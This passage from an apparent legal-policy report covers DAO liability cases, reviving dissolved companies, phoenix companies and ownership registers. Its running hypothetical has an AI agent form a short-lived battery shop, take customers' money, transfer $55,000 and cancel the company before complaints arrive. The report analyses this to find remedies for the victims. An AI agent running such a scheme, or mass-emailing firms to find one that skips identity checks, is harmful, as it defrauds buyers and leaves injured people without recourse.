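The Ooki case is weaker authority for serving an organization whose members are all unknown. At a hearing in December 2022, the CFTC revealed that Bean and Kistner held tokens and lived in the United States. In its *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (2022), the court told the CFTC to serve both men or explain why it could not. Orrick approved service only after the CFTC had served them, and he dated service from his approval, not from the chat message in September. A claimant who had searched hard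 and found no member could still ask for service by chat alone, but the CFTC did not have to win that argument.

### A judgment with nobody in court

Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO against the CFTC, probably because anyone who did would identify themselves as a member and might become personally liable for what the DAO did. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the investment firm Grayscale, gave this explanation in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*.

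When a defendant doesn't appear, a court can accept the claimant's factual allegations without testing them and enter a default judgment. Orrick did this on June 8, 2023, in the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). He fined the DAO $214,514 for each of three violations, a total of $643,542, and ordered its website to shut down. He declined to adopt the CFTC's proposed findings of fact. The order is good evidence that a court will enter judgment against an absent DAO, but the DAO never challenged the facts behind it.

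The shutdown may have mattered more than the fine. The order also covered companies that hosted the website or registered its domain name (McGinley, 2023, *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley*). Those companies can be located, and they have something to lose if they disobey a court.

It is unclear whether the CFTC ever collected the $643,542. The court's *Judgment* (2023) is against the DAO alone, so the obvious source of payment was a treasury that could be spent only by a vote of the token holders. The CFTC would probably have needed another ruling to take a holder's own money. It had an easier time with bZeroX's founders, whom it could name. Blockworks reports that they had to pay $250,000 in a separate settlement, which the CFTC announced when it sued the DAO.

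*Is A DAO A General Partnership, Unincorporated Association, Or Nothing At All?* notes that Orrick called the organization an association, while Burns called its predecessor a partnership. The association label was enough for the CFTC, which only needed a group it could sue and punish. The hack victims needed individuals who owed the group's debts, and partnership law makes partners liable for those debts.

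Federal law also made it easier for the CFTC to establish personal jurisdiction. The agency could rely on the DAO's contacts with the whole United States, including an advertisement Bean posted on Twitter, while the hack victims had to show that Bean had dealings with California. The bystander's injury claim would normally have to meet the stricter test, which requires contacts with the state where the suit is brought.

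### Investors as partners

Partnership liability helps a claimant most when one of the partners is rich. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 tokens of the Lido DAO on an exchange in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued the DAO for selling unregistered securities and sued four investment firms as its partners. Lido pools customers' cryptocurrency, uses it to help run the Ethereum blockchain, and keeps 5% of the rewards, or roughly $50 million a year. One of its three founders lived in Cyprus, another lived in the Cocos Islands, and the third's whereabouts were unknown.

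In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (Chhabria, 2024), Lido did not respond to the lawsuit. A company called Dolphin CL appeared instead and argued that nobody could sue Lido because it was only software that ran without human management. Chhabria rejected this argument because the complaint described an organization that made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees.

Chhabria then decided which investors could be partners. Unlike the hack victims in the bZx case, Samuels did not claim that every token holder was one. He included only those able to take a meaningful part in running the business:

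- **Paradigm** bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of the total, and helped guide Lido's development.
- **Andreessen Horowitz** bought $70 million worth and announced that it would take part in governance.
- **Dragonfly** bought $25 million worth, then used its votes to help approve a sale of more tokens to itself.
- **Robot Ventures** bought tokens, but the complaint did not allege that it had taken part in governance or planned to.

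Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot and let the others proceed. This test is fairer to small holders than the one in the bZx case. It also gives investors a reason to stay out of management, so the people best able to supervise a DAO might supervise it less.

The investors argued that a DAO cannot be a partnership because anyone can join by buying a token, while California law requires every existing partner to approve a new one. Chhabria replied that partners can change this rule by agreement, even an unspoken one, and that the founders had presumably done so when they designed the token. He also rejected Paradigm's argument that a firm with its own corporate form cannot be a partner, because California law allows companies to be partners.

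Chhabria relied on *Houghton v. Leshner*, a 2023 decision by Orrick about the DAO behind Compound, a crypto lending service. Token buyers alleged that the defendants had helped design the business, persuaded exchanges to offer its token, paid for promotional videos and encouraged people to vote. Orrick let the claims continue and left the extent of each partner's liability to a later stage, when the court would have full evidence.

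In October 2025, a federal appeals court refused to send token buyers' claims against one DAO's partners to private arbitration, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit* (2025). The partners had asked too late, and the arbitration agreement did not let people who hadn't signed it enforce it. The court did not decide whether the partners owed anything.

| Case | Type of ruling | Who could be responsible | Money involved |
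|---|---|---|---|
| bZx (2023) | Refusal to dismiss most claims | Everyone who held the token | $1.7 million lost by the named plaintiffs |
| Ooki (2023) | Default judgment | The DAO, as an association | $643,542 fine |
| Compound (2023) | Refusal to dismiss | Defendants who helped design and govern the DAO | No award in this ruling |
| Lido (2024) | Refusal to dismiss most claims | Holders able to take a meaningful part in management | No award in this ruling |

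Only the Ooki case in this table produced an order to pay. The law professor Eric Goldman cautions in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* that Samuels's case could still fail after the early ruling. He adds that if buying a token on an exchange makes someone a partner who is liable for old debts, many people will stop buying tokens.

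### Registering to escape the default rule

Goldman suggests forming the DAO as a legal entity that protects its investors, which lawyers call a wrapper. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* likewise treated the bZx decision as a reason for DAOs to rethink their structure. DAOs could already form legal entities in Wyoming and Tennessee, and also in Utah, according to Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners*. Wyoming has since added a nonprofit association designed for DAOs.

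If a DAO has a legal wrapper, such as an LLC, a claimant knows the organization's name and has someone to deliver papers to. Without one, the CFTC took three months to solve that problem. But a wrapper also means that members are no longer personally liable as partners. If the bZx DAO had been an LLC with an empty treasury, the hack victims would have had to prove that Kistner or an investor was personally careless, or persuade a court to pierce the veil.

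Registration does not by itself reveal who holds the tokens or casts the deciding votes. A DAO can also register something other than its main business, and a wrapper limits liability only for the business that operates through it. Lido's founders set up several companies to run a website, and those companies repeatedly denied in their own documents that they had any control over Lido. A search of a company register would have found only businesses that disclaimed responsibility. Chhabria did not let the arrangement protect the investors, because the website companies were not the business Samuels was suing.

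The pressure to register is also uneven. Andreessen Horowitz and Paradigm have large assets that a court can find, so unlimited liability is a serious threat to them. An anonymous holder with little money has much less reason to worry and may value secrecy more.

### When an AI agent runs the business

If the agent in the battery example had sold the packs without forming an LLC, a sole founder who kept the profits would owe the full $260,000 as the owner of an unregistered business. Claimants would not need partnership law. Two founders who shared control and profits would each owe the full amount as partners. A founder who never looked at the shop would gain little by saying that the agent made all the decisions, since partners can leave the management of a business to someone else.

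Token holders who let AI agents vote for them would probably also remain exposed to liability. The bZx and Ooki decisions depended on holders' right to vote, not on how often they used it. Under the Lido test, a large holder that tells an agent how to vote still takes part in management.

The rule fails if no human shares control or profit. California's definitions of a partnership and of an unincorporated association both require at least two persons, and an AI agent is not a person. Dolphin's argument that Lido was just software failed because people voted, hired staff and ran the treasury. The same argument would be much stronger for a single agent that chose its own stock, kept its earnings in cryptocurrency and paid nobody. Orrick rejected the argument only on the facts before him. Where the rule fails, a claimant would have to sue whoever built or released the agent, under ordinary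 negligence and product liability rules. A founder who had given up both control and profits could at least deny being an owner.

Two people's agents could also create a partnership that neither person planned. If one person's agent bought battery packs, another's sold them, and the two agents agreed to run the shop together and split the profits, a court might treat their owners as partners, because people can form a partnership without intending to. No DAO case has decided this, and an owner who knew nothing of the agreement would argue that he never agreed to do business with anyone.

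The same reasoning gives the buyers another way to reach the supplier that received $55,000. Since companies can be partners, the buyers could argue that the LLC and the supplier ran the battery business jointly, which would make the supplier liable for all of the business's debts. They would need evidence that the two companies shared management or profits, because a supplier that simply sells goods for a price is not a partner. With that evidence, they could collect from the supplier without piercing either company's veil. The bystander could still recover no more than the supplier owned.

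The Ooki method of service would work less well on a shop run by an agent. In Ooki, the CFTC could point to a forum post as proof that people had seen its lawsuit. The buyers could ask to send the papers through the shop's help chat, but the agent might be the only one to read them, and by day 30 the chat might no longer exist. The buyers would have more success serving a person named on the shop's bank or payment account. A court order to web hosts could stop an agent that was still selling, but it would not return money taken by one that had finished.

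A founder who understands these rules has a good reason to pay for an LLC. Claimants then get a company name and a registered agent, but lose their automatic claim on the founder's own money.

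## Whether closing a company defeats claims against it

The founder of the 21-day company pays to end it through an agent on day 21, but this doesn't cancel the company's debts. In Delaware, in Britain and under the model law that many American states follow, claimants have ways to pursue a closed company for months or years. They are more likely to lose because the company's money is gone than because the company has closed. Closure also makes more work for claimants, which gives whoever holds the money more time to spend it.

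### How long claims last

Under the corporation chapter of the Delaware Code, a dissolved corporation continues "for the term of 3 years" so that it can sue, defend lawsuits and pay its debts. The Court of Chancery can extend the period, and a lawsuit filed before the period ends continues until judgment. National Law Review describes a claimant named Akrout whose claims against a dissolved corporation failed because he filed one day late.

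Some claims can be brought much later, even more than ten years after a company dissolves. In *Anderson v. Krafft Murphy* (2013), the Delaware Supreme Court considered asbestos claims against a plastering company that had dissolved in 1999. The company's only assets were insurance policies that could still pay out. Stigi and Hill explain that the court found no general time limit on such lawsuits in the dissolution statute, but that a corporation that has finished winding up can act only through a court-appointed trustee or receiver. Being able to sue helps a claimant only if the receiver has something to collect.

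A Delaware corporation can choose a slower and safer way to close. It mails a notice to known claimants, publishes it for two weeks, and gives them at least 60 days to submit claims. It then asks the court how much security to set aside for claims likely to appear in the next five years or more, and waits 150 days after its last rejection of a claim before paying shareholders. In return, claimants who received the notice and missed the deadline lose their claims, and shareholders owe nothing on lawsuits that start after the three-year wind-up period. A founder who wants to disappear would skip this process. The corporation would still have to plan for claims likely to arise within ten years, but no court would check the plan.

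The Model Business Corporation Act has similar optional notices. New Hampshire's version, in the New Hampshire General Court's *Known Claims Against Dissolved Corporation*, lets a corporation write to known claimants and set a deadline at least 120 days away. For unknown claims, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Unknown claims against dissolved corporation* lets a corporation publish a notice. Anyone who doesn't submit a claim within three years of that notice can collect only from a limited set of assets. Delaware's draft AIC law uses the same two periods. An AI agent could send 400 of these notices for the price of postage. They protect creditors, and they also protect the company by shortening the time for claims.

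Britain allows more time. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a claimant has six years from a company's dissolution to ask a court to restore it to the register. For a personal injury claim, the claimant can apply "at any time", provided the injury claim itself is not too old. In deciding whether it is, the court can ignore the time since the company was dissolved. Any money left in the company's bank account passes to the Crown on dissolution, according to Companies House, so the founder can't withdraw it later.

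| Type of company | Whom a claimant can sue after closure | Main time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | The corporation, and later a receiver | Three years for the corporation itself |
| Delaware LLC | A receiver, or the LLC if a court revives it | None on asking for a receiver |
| Model Act corporation | The corporation | After notice, at least 120 days for known claims; three years for others |
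| UK company | The company, once a court restores it | Six years; no fixed limit for personal injury |

### Bringing back a cancelled LLC

Delaware LLCs have no three-year period. The people winding up an LLC can defend lawsuits in its name only until they file the certificate of cancellation. After that, the Delaware Code lets a creditor, or anyone else with good cause, ask the Court of Chancery "at any time" to appoint a receiver. The court can also revive the LLC by nullifying the cancellation.

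The Delaware Courts opinion in *In re Reinz Wisconsin Gasket, LLC*, issued on April 2, 2026, is a recent test of both remedies. Linda Cook had sued the LLC and other companies in Massachusetts over her husband's death from mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. In July 2022 her lawyers asked to question a witness about the LLC's assets and insurance. The LLC filed to cancel its legal existence on August 30, while six cases were pending against it. Two days later its lawyer indicated that no witness would appear.

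Cook went to the Court of Chancery 24 days after the cancellation. She got a receiver by showing that the LLC was reasonably likely to have undistributed assets. To revive the LLC, she had to prove that it had more likely than not broken the rules on winding up. The receiver investigated for almost 20 months and reported 33 insurance policies, but Cook lost. *Chancery Declines to Nullify LLC Certificate of Cancellation* (2026) explains that an LLC must provide for claims only as far as its assets allow, so one without assets can lawfully close without providing for any claims. A right to sue someone counts as an asset only if it could reasonably help pay the claims.

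The 21-day company would be easier to revive. It had up to $4,270, and its records would show which customers had paid and received nothing. If it filed to cancel without setting that money aside for them, it broke the rules. It may also have a claim to recover the $55,000. But if the second company was a real supplier that charged a fair price, the buyers and the bystander could recover at most $4,270 by going to court.

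Only Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint the receiver, so the buyers in thirty states would do best to file one petition together. The bystander would normally sue for the injury in the state where the fire happened, and so would have to litigate in two states, as Cook did. After three and a half years in Delaware, Cook still had no company to collect from.

### Getting the $55,000 back

Under the Delaware Code, a member who knowingly takes money that creditors should have received during winding up has to return it if a lawsuit begins within three years. The member owes the money to the LLC, not to its customers, so someone has to act for the LLC first. A founder who left everything to an AI agent could say he didn't know about the unpaid orders, but a court might doubt him if he emptied the account while the shop was still taking orders.

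The $55,000 went to a company that may not be a member at all. To recover it, claimants would use voidable-transfer law, which lets a creditor sue whoever received a debtor's property. Nearly every American state has a version based on a uniform act, and a creditor usually doesn't have to revive the LLC to use it. Delaware's version has two main tests:

- **Intent.** The company made the payment in order to hinder, delay or defraud a creditor. Courts look for signs such as a recipient with the same owner, a hidden transfer, or a payment that took nearly everything the company had.
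- **Unfair exchange.** The company did not get reasonably equivalent value. It was also insolvent, was left with too little for its business, or should have expected debts it couldn't pay.

The second test matters most when software ran the company, because the claimant does not need to show what anyone intended. If the second company sent no batteries, or sent worthless ones, the bank record and the empty warehouse provide most of the evidence the claimant needs. But the part of this test that relies on insolvency alone protects only people who were already creditors at the time of the payment. Buyers who had paid for their packs would qualify. The bystander, who was injured later, would probably have to show that the payment left the shop with too little money to operate.

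Creditors generally have four years from the payment to sue. If they prove intent, they can also sue within one year of when they could reasonably have discovered the payment. A founder who received money as a member may be safe after three years, because the LLC statute then ends liability for those payments, including liability under "other applicable law". A recipient who acted in good faith and gave fair value keeps the money.

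A creditor who sues alone can recover up to the full amount of its claim, so the first claimant to win may take most or all of the $55,000. If the bystander won first, the buyers could get nothing. If the buyers won first, they would each get about $137 of the $150 they paid. A receiver would collect the money for everyone and treat all the victims equally, which would give the bystander about $45,600. The bystander therefore has a reason to avoid receivership.

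Claimants can sometimes also pursue a business that takes over from the old one. In general, a company that buys another's assets does not take on its debts. Courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to pay the debts, if the deal was really a merger, if the new company merely continues the old one, or if the sale was a fraud on creditors. California and a few other states add an exception for some injuries from defective products, when the successor keeps making the same product line.

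These rules suit a factory better than a shop run by an agent. Suppose the founder opens a second battery shop on day 22 with a copy of the same agent. The first LLC sold nothing to the second, and it never had machinery, a lease or staff. A court would have to decide whether copying instructions, product listings and customer data amounts to transferring the business. Common ownership is usually the best evidence that one company continues another, but a claimant may not know who owned either company.

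### The 21-day company, date by date

The calendar below starts the example on January 6, 2027. The events up to February 4 come from the example. The wait for a receiver is a little over ten months, the same as Cook's. The other dates are assumptions, and they allow two years for the main lawsuit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 6, 2027 (day 1) | The agent forms the LLC |
| January 25 (day 20) | The LLC pays $55,000 to the second company |
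| January 26 (day 21) | The agent files to cancel the LLC |
| February 4 (day 30) | Complaints begin, and a battery fire injures the bystander |
| April 5 (day 90) | The bystander asks for a receiver |
| February 2028 | The court appoints one |
| May 2028 | Bank records identify the founder and the second company's owner |
| June 2028 | The bystander sues both |
| June 2030 | The court enters judgment |
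| After June 2030 | The bystander tries to trace and collect the $55,000 |

The main lawsuit takes longest, at two years. Identifying the founder takes 13 months from the petition and is the step most likely to fail. By the time of the judgment, whoever received the $55,000 has had it for over three years. The bystander should therefore ask for an order freezing the money when the lawsuit starts, which voidable-transfer law allows.

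The buyers' first deadline comes much earlier. Under federal law, a credit-card customer whose goods never came has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to dispute it in writing. For a statement sent on February 1, 2027, the deadline is April 2, three days before the bystander asks for a receiver. Card networks often allow more time and also handle complaints about faulty goods. A buyer who disputes the charge could get the whole $150 back without knowing who owned the shop.

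The bystander has no card payment to dispute. Many states, including California and Delaware, allow two years to sue over a personal injury, so the deadline is February 4, 2029. On the calendar above, the bystander meets it with about eight months to spare. But if the receiver took as long to report as the one in Cook's case, the bystander would not learn the founder's name until October 2029. A court might allow extra time because the founder hid, but the bystander could not count on that. The three-year limit on recovering money from a member would expire in January 2030, and the four-year limit for the $55,000 payment in January 2031.

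In some states, a good lawyer would try the faster route of suing unnamed defendants and then demanding records from the bank or payment firm, which could produce a name in a few months. The receiver in Cook's case also had a harder job, because he was looking for decades-old insurance policies, while the battery shop had a single recent bank account.

### Phoenix companies in Australia and Britain

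A phoenix company carries on the business of one that closed to escape its debts. In a 2018 report for three Australian government agencies, the accounting firm PwC estimated the direct cost of phoenix activity in Australia at A$2.85 billion to A$5.13 billion for the 2015–16 financial year. Unpaid businesses bore between A$1.16 billion and A$3.17 billion of that. The range is wide because investigators can't easily tell a phoenix from a failed business whose owner honestly started again.

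Australia's 2020 law against illegal phoenixing covers "creditor-defeating dispositions". These are transfers of company property for less than its market value, or the best price reasonably available, that keep the property from creditors or significantly delay their access to it. Officers who make such transfers, and advisers who encourage them, can commit an offence. The corporate regulator can order a recipient to return the property and does not have to go to court first. The law also limits the backdating of directors' resignations, which people had used to make it look as if someone else was in charge when the company failed.

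Another law that year created director identity numbers. Each director verifies their identity once and keeps the same number for life across all their companies. Existing company directors had until November 30, 2022, to apply. The number would link a hundred copies of the 21-day company if one person directed them all, but not if each copy had a different hired director with a genuine number. In 2023 the government cancelled a wider overhaul of business registers meant to accompany the numbers. There is no good before-and-after estimate of how much phoenix activity either law prevented.

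The *Rating (Coronavirus) and Directors Disqualification (Dissolved Companies) Act 2021* let British officials investigate directors of dissolved companies, ban them from running companies, and seek compensation for creditors. Previously, this kind of ban covered only insolvent companies, so a director could avoid scrutiny by having the company struck off. Britain publishes counts that make the law's results easier to judge. The Insolvency Service's *Section 6 director disqualifications by insolvency procedure by financial year* shows that the first ban under the new power came in June 2022.

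| Financial year | Bans for unfit conduct | Bans that concerned dissolved companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 895 | 25 |
| 2023/24 | 1,169 | 40 |
| 2024/25 | 968 | 13 |
| 2025/26 | 1,044 | 3 |

The last row comes from the Insolvency Service's yearly enforcement figures. In April 2026, none of its 92 bans concerned a dissolved company (Insolvency Service, 2026). These figures don't measure how many directors the power deterred. Investigators have also been busy with fraud on pandemic loans, which featured in 773 of the 1,044 bans in 2025/26. But Britain dissolves hundreds of thousands of companies a year, and three bans are unlikely to deter anyone planning to close one.

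Enforcement against phoenix companies is small compared with the losses they cause. In January 2026 a Treasury minister, Lord Livermore, told Parliament that phoenix companies accounted for 22% of the £3.8 billion in tax that the government wrote off or gave up collecting in 2022–23, according to Parallel Parliament's *Insolvency* (2026). That is about £836 million. A commentator quoted in London Loves Business' *Losses to HMRC were 836 million in 2022-23* counted 6,274 director bans from 2018 to 2024, only seven of them for abusive phoenixing. Compensation orders and agreements against directors of all kinds of companies came to about £4.5 million in 2025/26, or roughly £36,000 each.

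Livermore also said the government will recruit 50 people for a taskforce on phoenix companies, make more directors personally liable for company taxes, and double the tax it protects with upfront deposits to £250 million by 2026–27. The deposits look the most useful against a short-lived company, because the government has the money before the company closes. A ban only keeps a director out of the next company, which may not matter to a founder who hires someone else as director.

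### Slowing down the exit

Delaware could require an LLC to wait before it cancels, for example until 90 days after its last sale. Under that rule, the 21-day company would still have existed when complaints began on day 30. The buyers could have served papers on its registered agent, and nobody would have needed a receiver. An honest founder closing a failed shop would mostly have extra paperwork, and would perhaps pay another year's $400 tax. The legislature could exempt companies that never traded. But the wait alone would not keep the $55,000 in the account.

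Public notice is only useful if the right people see it. Anyone who sees the notice of a British closure can object easily. Objectors must use an online form from December 1, 2026, and the process should take about five minutes, according to Companies House's September announcement, *Objections to company strike off to be submitted online only* (2026). But few people who bought a $150 battery pack read official notices. Requiring the company to email every customer from its last three months would reach far more of them, and an agent that took 400 orders already has the customers' addresses. The email would still miss the bystander, who wasn't a customer.

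Holding back the shop's receipts would do more for the buyers. Payment firms already keep part of some risky sellers' receipts in reserve. If the shop's payment firm held 20% for 120 days, it would have $12,000 on day 21, or $30 for each buyer if no one else could claim it. If it held each payment until delivery, buyers who received nothing could get a full refund.

Withholding money also costs honest shops. One with steady sales of $60,000 a month would have about $48,000 tied up under the 20% rule. Borrowing that sum at 12% a year would cost $5,760 in interest, or 0.8% of sales, which is a lot for a shop that keeps 5% as profit. Holding money until delivery would be worse for a new seller that uses customers' payments to buy stock. A rule limited to a company's first few months, with early release for sellers who prove delivery, would burden fewer honest firms and still cover all 21 days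 of this company's life.

Logs should last at least as long as the claims they could prove. For a Delaware LLC, that means at least four years from the last payment, to match the usual limit in voidable-transfer law, and longer if a lawsuit is pending. Storing text from a three-week business costs almost nothing. The firm that hosts the agent or an outside record-keeper could hold a copy that the founder can't delete, at the cost of keeping customers' personal details for longer. American banks already have to keep many account records for five years, so the payment trail may outlast the agent's own records. (The AIC draft's two-year rule would be too short.)

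Delaware has started to fix the problem of serving papers on a closed company, but only for corporations. *House Bill 353* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), in force since August 1, requires a dissolving corporation to agree that claimants can serve the Secretary of State, who forwards the papers to an address the corporation supplied. *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law and Alternative Entity Statutes*, a summary by Carroll, Gerber and colleagues (2026), lists no such change for LLCs, and Cook had to publish a notice instead.

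Extending the rule to LLCs would put little burden on honest founders, who would only have to keep an address up to date. The state could go further and require a named human to stay reachable for four years after closure, with a penalty for ignoring court papers. In the timeline above, this could remove most of the 13 months spent on identification and leave the bystander much more of the two-year period to sue. It would not help if the address were false or the named person were a nominee who knew nothing about the business.

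## Whether ownership registers find the person in control

In the timeline for the 21-day company, the bystander needed 13 months and a court-appointed receiver to learn the founder's name. A register of beneficial owners could cut the search to an afternoon, because an official would keep the owner's name on file after the company closed. The register helps only if the company reports the right person, and the evidence on that is discouraging.

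### Emails from invented customers

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, expects authorities to be able to find out who controls any company. More than 180 countries have committed to its standards. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the firms that form companies for customers collect the information authorities would need. They posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. In each email they asked what a company would cost, and in nearly all they also asked which identity documents the customer would have to supply.

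In every email, a consultant wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep the matter confidential. The ordinary consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway. One riskier consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. Another was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for a Muslim charity. Other emails mentioned FATF's rules or possible penalties, or offered to pay extra for secrecy. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so differences in the replies should come from what the emails said.

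In 48% of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, meaning a notarized or certified copy of an official photo document. Some of these firms accepted an ordinary scan. More worryingly, in 22% of replies the firm asked for no identity document at all.

The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to contact before one offered a company with no identity check. A higher count means better enforcement. If 5% of approaches end in such an offer, the count is 20. Tax havens scored 25.2, developing countries 12 and rich countries 7.8. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered a company without checking identity.

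More than three-quarters of the emails to American firms got no answer, and 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Firms in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the worst. EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a research brief on the experiment, suggests that results depend heavily on whether governments regulate and audit these firms. The United States did not license them. Poorer countries did better than rich ones, so cost is probably not the main obstacle.

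| Customer's email | Firms to contact, international sample | Firms to contact, US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 11.5 | 9 |
| Corruption risk | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Terrorism risk | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Mentions FATF's rules | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Mentions penalties | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Offers extra money for secrecy | 16.6 | Not tested |

The firms were more careful with the customer who looked like a terrorist financier, but they treated the one who looked corrupt much like any other customer. Telling firms about the rules made little difference. In the United States, mentioning the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reduced the number of unchecked offers. Mentioning FATF penalties to firms in other countries had no clear effect.

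Offering extra money had a less damaging effect than the researchers' summary suggests. Firms that were offered a premium were less likely to demand certified documents (14.2% of approaches, compared with 18.9%), but no more likely to offer a company without asking for any documents.

The experiment has two other limits. The researchers never bought a company, so some firms might have asked for identification before taking payment. Many firms also never replied, which may have been a polite way to avoid a suspicious customer. To check this, the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless question, whether they were still in business, and more than 90% ignored that too. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), a later journal version, covers 176 countries.

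AI agents make these counts less reassuring. A person would have found it tedious to contact 25 firms, but an agent can email 100 in minutes. If firms decided independently and made unchecked offers at the tax havens' average rate, 100 emails would have about a 98% chance of producing at least one. Careful firms therefore protect the public much less if a few careless ones remain.

### Ten years of new rules

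The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds.

| Result of the approach | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Offer with no identity document | 8.7% | 10% |
| Request for weaker identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Request for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
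| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |

The average number of firms a customer had to contact fell from 11 to 10. That change is too small to prove a decline, especially since the two rounds used different lists of firms. Refusals also rose by about as much as requests for certified documents fell. But these figures show no clear improvement, even though many governments tightened their rules between the two rounds.

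Findley and colleagues also compared the first-round results with each jurisdiction's 2010 laws. Stricter laws were associated with better behaviour but explained only about 17% of the variation between jurisdictions. The United States was the most important exception, with practice much worse than expected from its laws. This later paper gives the rich countries' first-round count as around 10 instead of 7.8, which narrows the gap with developing countries but still leaves the tax havens well ahead.

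One possible reason for the lack of progress is that governments spent the decade building ownership registers without checking what companies reported, so formation firms had no more reason than before to ask for a passport.

### The American register

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a federal database of company owners. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, wrote a rule in 2022 that covered about 32.6 million companies. Randall (2026) writes in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* that FinCEN had received about 10 million ownership reports by December 2024.

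In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its beneficial owners. It made the exemption permanent in a final rule that took effect on August 14, 2026, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. FinCEN estimates that the reporting duty now covers about 28,000 foreign companies, fewer than one in a thousand of the number originally covered. These companies have to report only their foreign owners.

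The U.S. Department of the Treasury's announcement, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), calls the old reporting duty a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners". FinCEN also plans to delete what Americans have already reported. According to Randall, this covers about 15 million reports, and the deadline is February 2027.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27 to restore the duty and stop the deletion. They argue that an agency cannot repeal an act of Congress by exempting almost everyone it covers. According to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026), the Treasury responds that the Act lets the Secretary exempt classes of companies and that the reports do not justify the burden on small businesses. The Secretary has that power, but exempting 99.9% of companies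 leaves very little of the Act in operation.

The states' argument about deletion looks stronger. The Act requires FinCEN to keep each report for at least five years after the company terminates, and most of the exempted companies still exist. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) adds that FinCEN announced the deletion without asking for public comment. If FinCEN deletes the reports before a court rules, the states could restore the reporting duty but not recover the old data.

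Business groups had meanwhile taken their own cases about the Act to the Supreme Court. The Court declined to hear them on the first day of its 2026 term, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*. The refusal does not affect the exemption.

States can still require their own reports. The law firm Troutman notes that New York's LLC Transparency Act, in force since January 1, 2026, covers foreign LLCs registered to do business in the state. It would not cover a Delaware LLC that shipped battery packs to New York customers without registering there.

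The original federal rule might not have helped the bystander much either. It gave a new company 30 days to report, so the 21-day company could have closed before its report was due. Under FinCEN's guidance, such a company still had to report, but a founder who planned to disappear could have ignored that. Investigators could search the database, and banks could do so with the customer's consent, but the public, including private claimants, could not. The bystander would have needed a public agency to take up the case.

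### Britain starts checking names

British companies have had to name their "people with significant control" since 2016, and anyone can search the register for free. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control* (2026) covers people with more than 25% of the shares or votes, people with power over the directors, and people who have significant influence without any formal ownership.

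For most of its life the register accepted whatever details companies entered. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found a controller called Jesus Christ, whose country of residence was "Heaven", and another called Mr XXXXXX. Stolen details are harder to spot than jokes like these, because the name and address may belong to a real person who has never heard of the company. Companies House has removed 151,000 company addresses since March 2024 to protect people from this misuse, according to *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register*. It also removed 73,000 incorporation documents that it suspected of using another person's details, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026).

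Identity checks became compulsory on November 18, 2025. A new company's directors must now verify their identity before it can form, and its controllers have 14 days afterwards to verify theirs. Existing directors and controllers had staggered deadlines over the following year.

*Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) cites official figures showing that only 55% of directors and 42% of controllers had confirmed a verified identity by the end of June 2026. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that by November 11, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements and another 11.4% were on the way to compliance or enforcement. The remaining 0.5% is roughly 27,000 of the about 5.5 million companies on the register.

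The checks have improved the data. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal details and 14,000 inaccurate addresses for controllers. The register therefore had many errors, but the figures don't measure how many hidden owners the checks exposed, because someone who corrects a misspelled name was probably not hiding.

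Enforcement has been mild so far. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced its first convictions in September. A court fined three directors £80, £166 and £307, plus costs. Two had acted as directors without verifying their identities, and the third had let one of them continue. All three were on the public register under their own names, so the cases are little guide to how the system would handle someone using a false name. Spotlight on Corruption puts the maximum fine at £2,000, which is small compared with the $60,000 the 21-day company took in.

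The government has not set a date for identity checks on limited partnerships, companies that serve as directors, or the officers of companies that control other companies. It has also postponed checks on the people who file documents until November 2026 at the earliest, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Identity verification*. Because of this delay, if an AI agent did the filing, the papers would name a verified director, but Companies House would not know who had set the agent to work.

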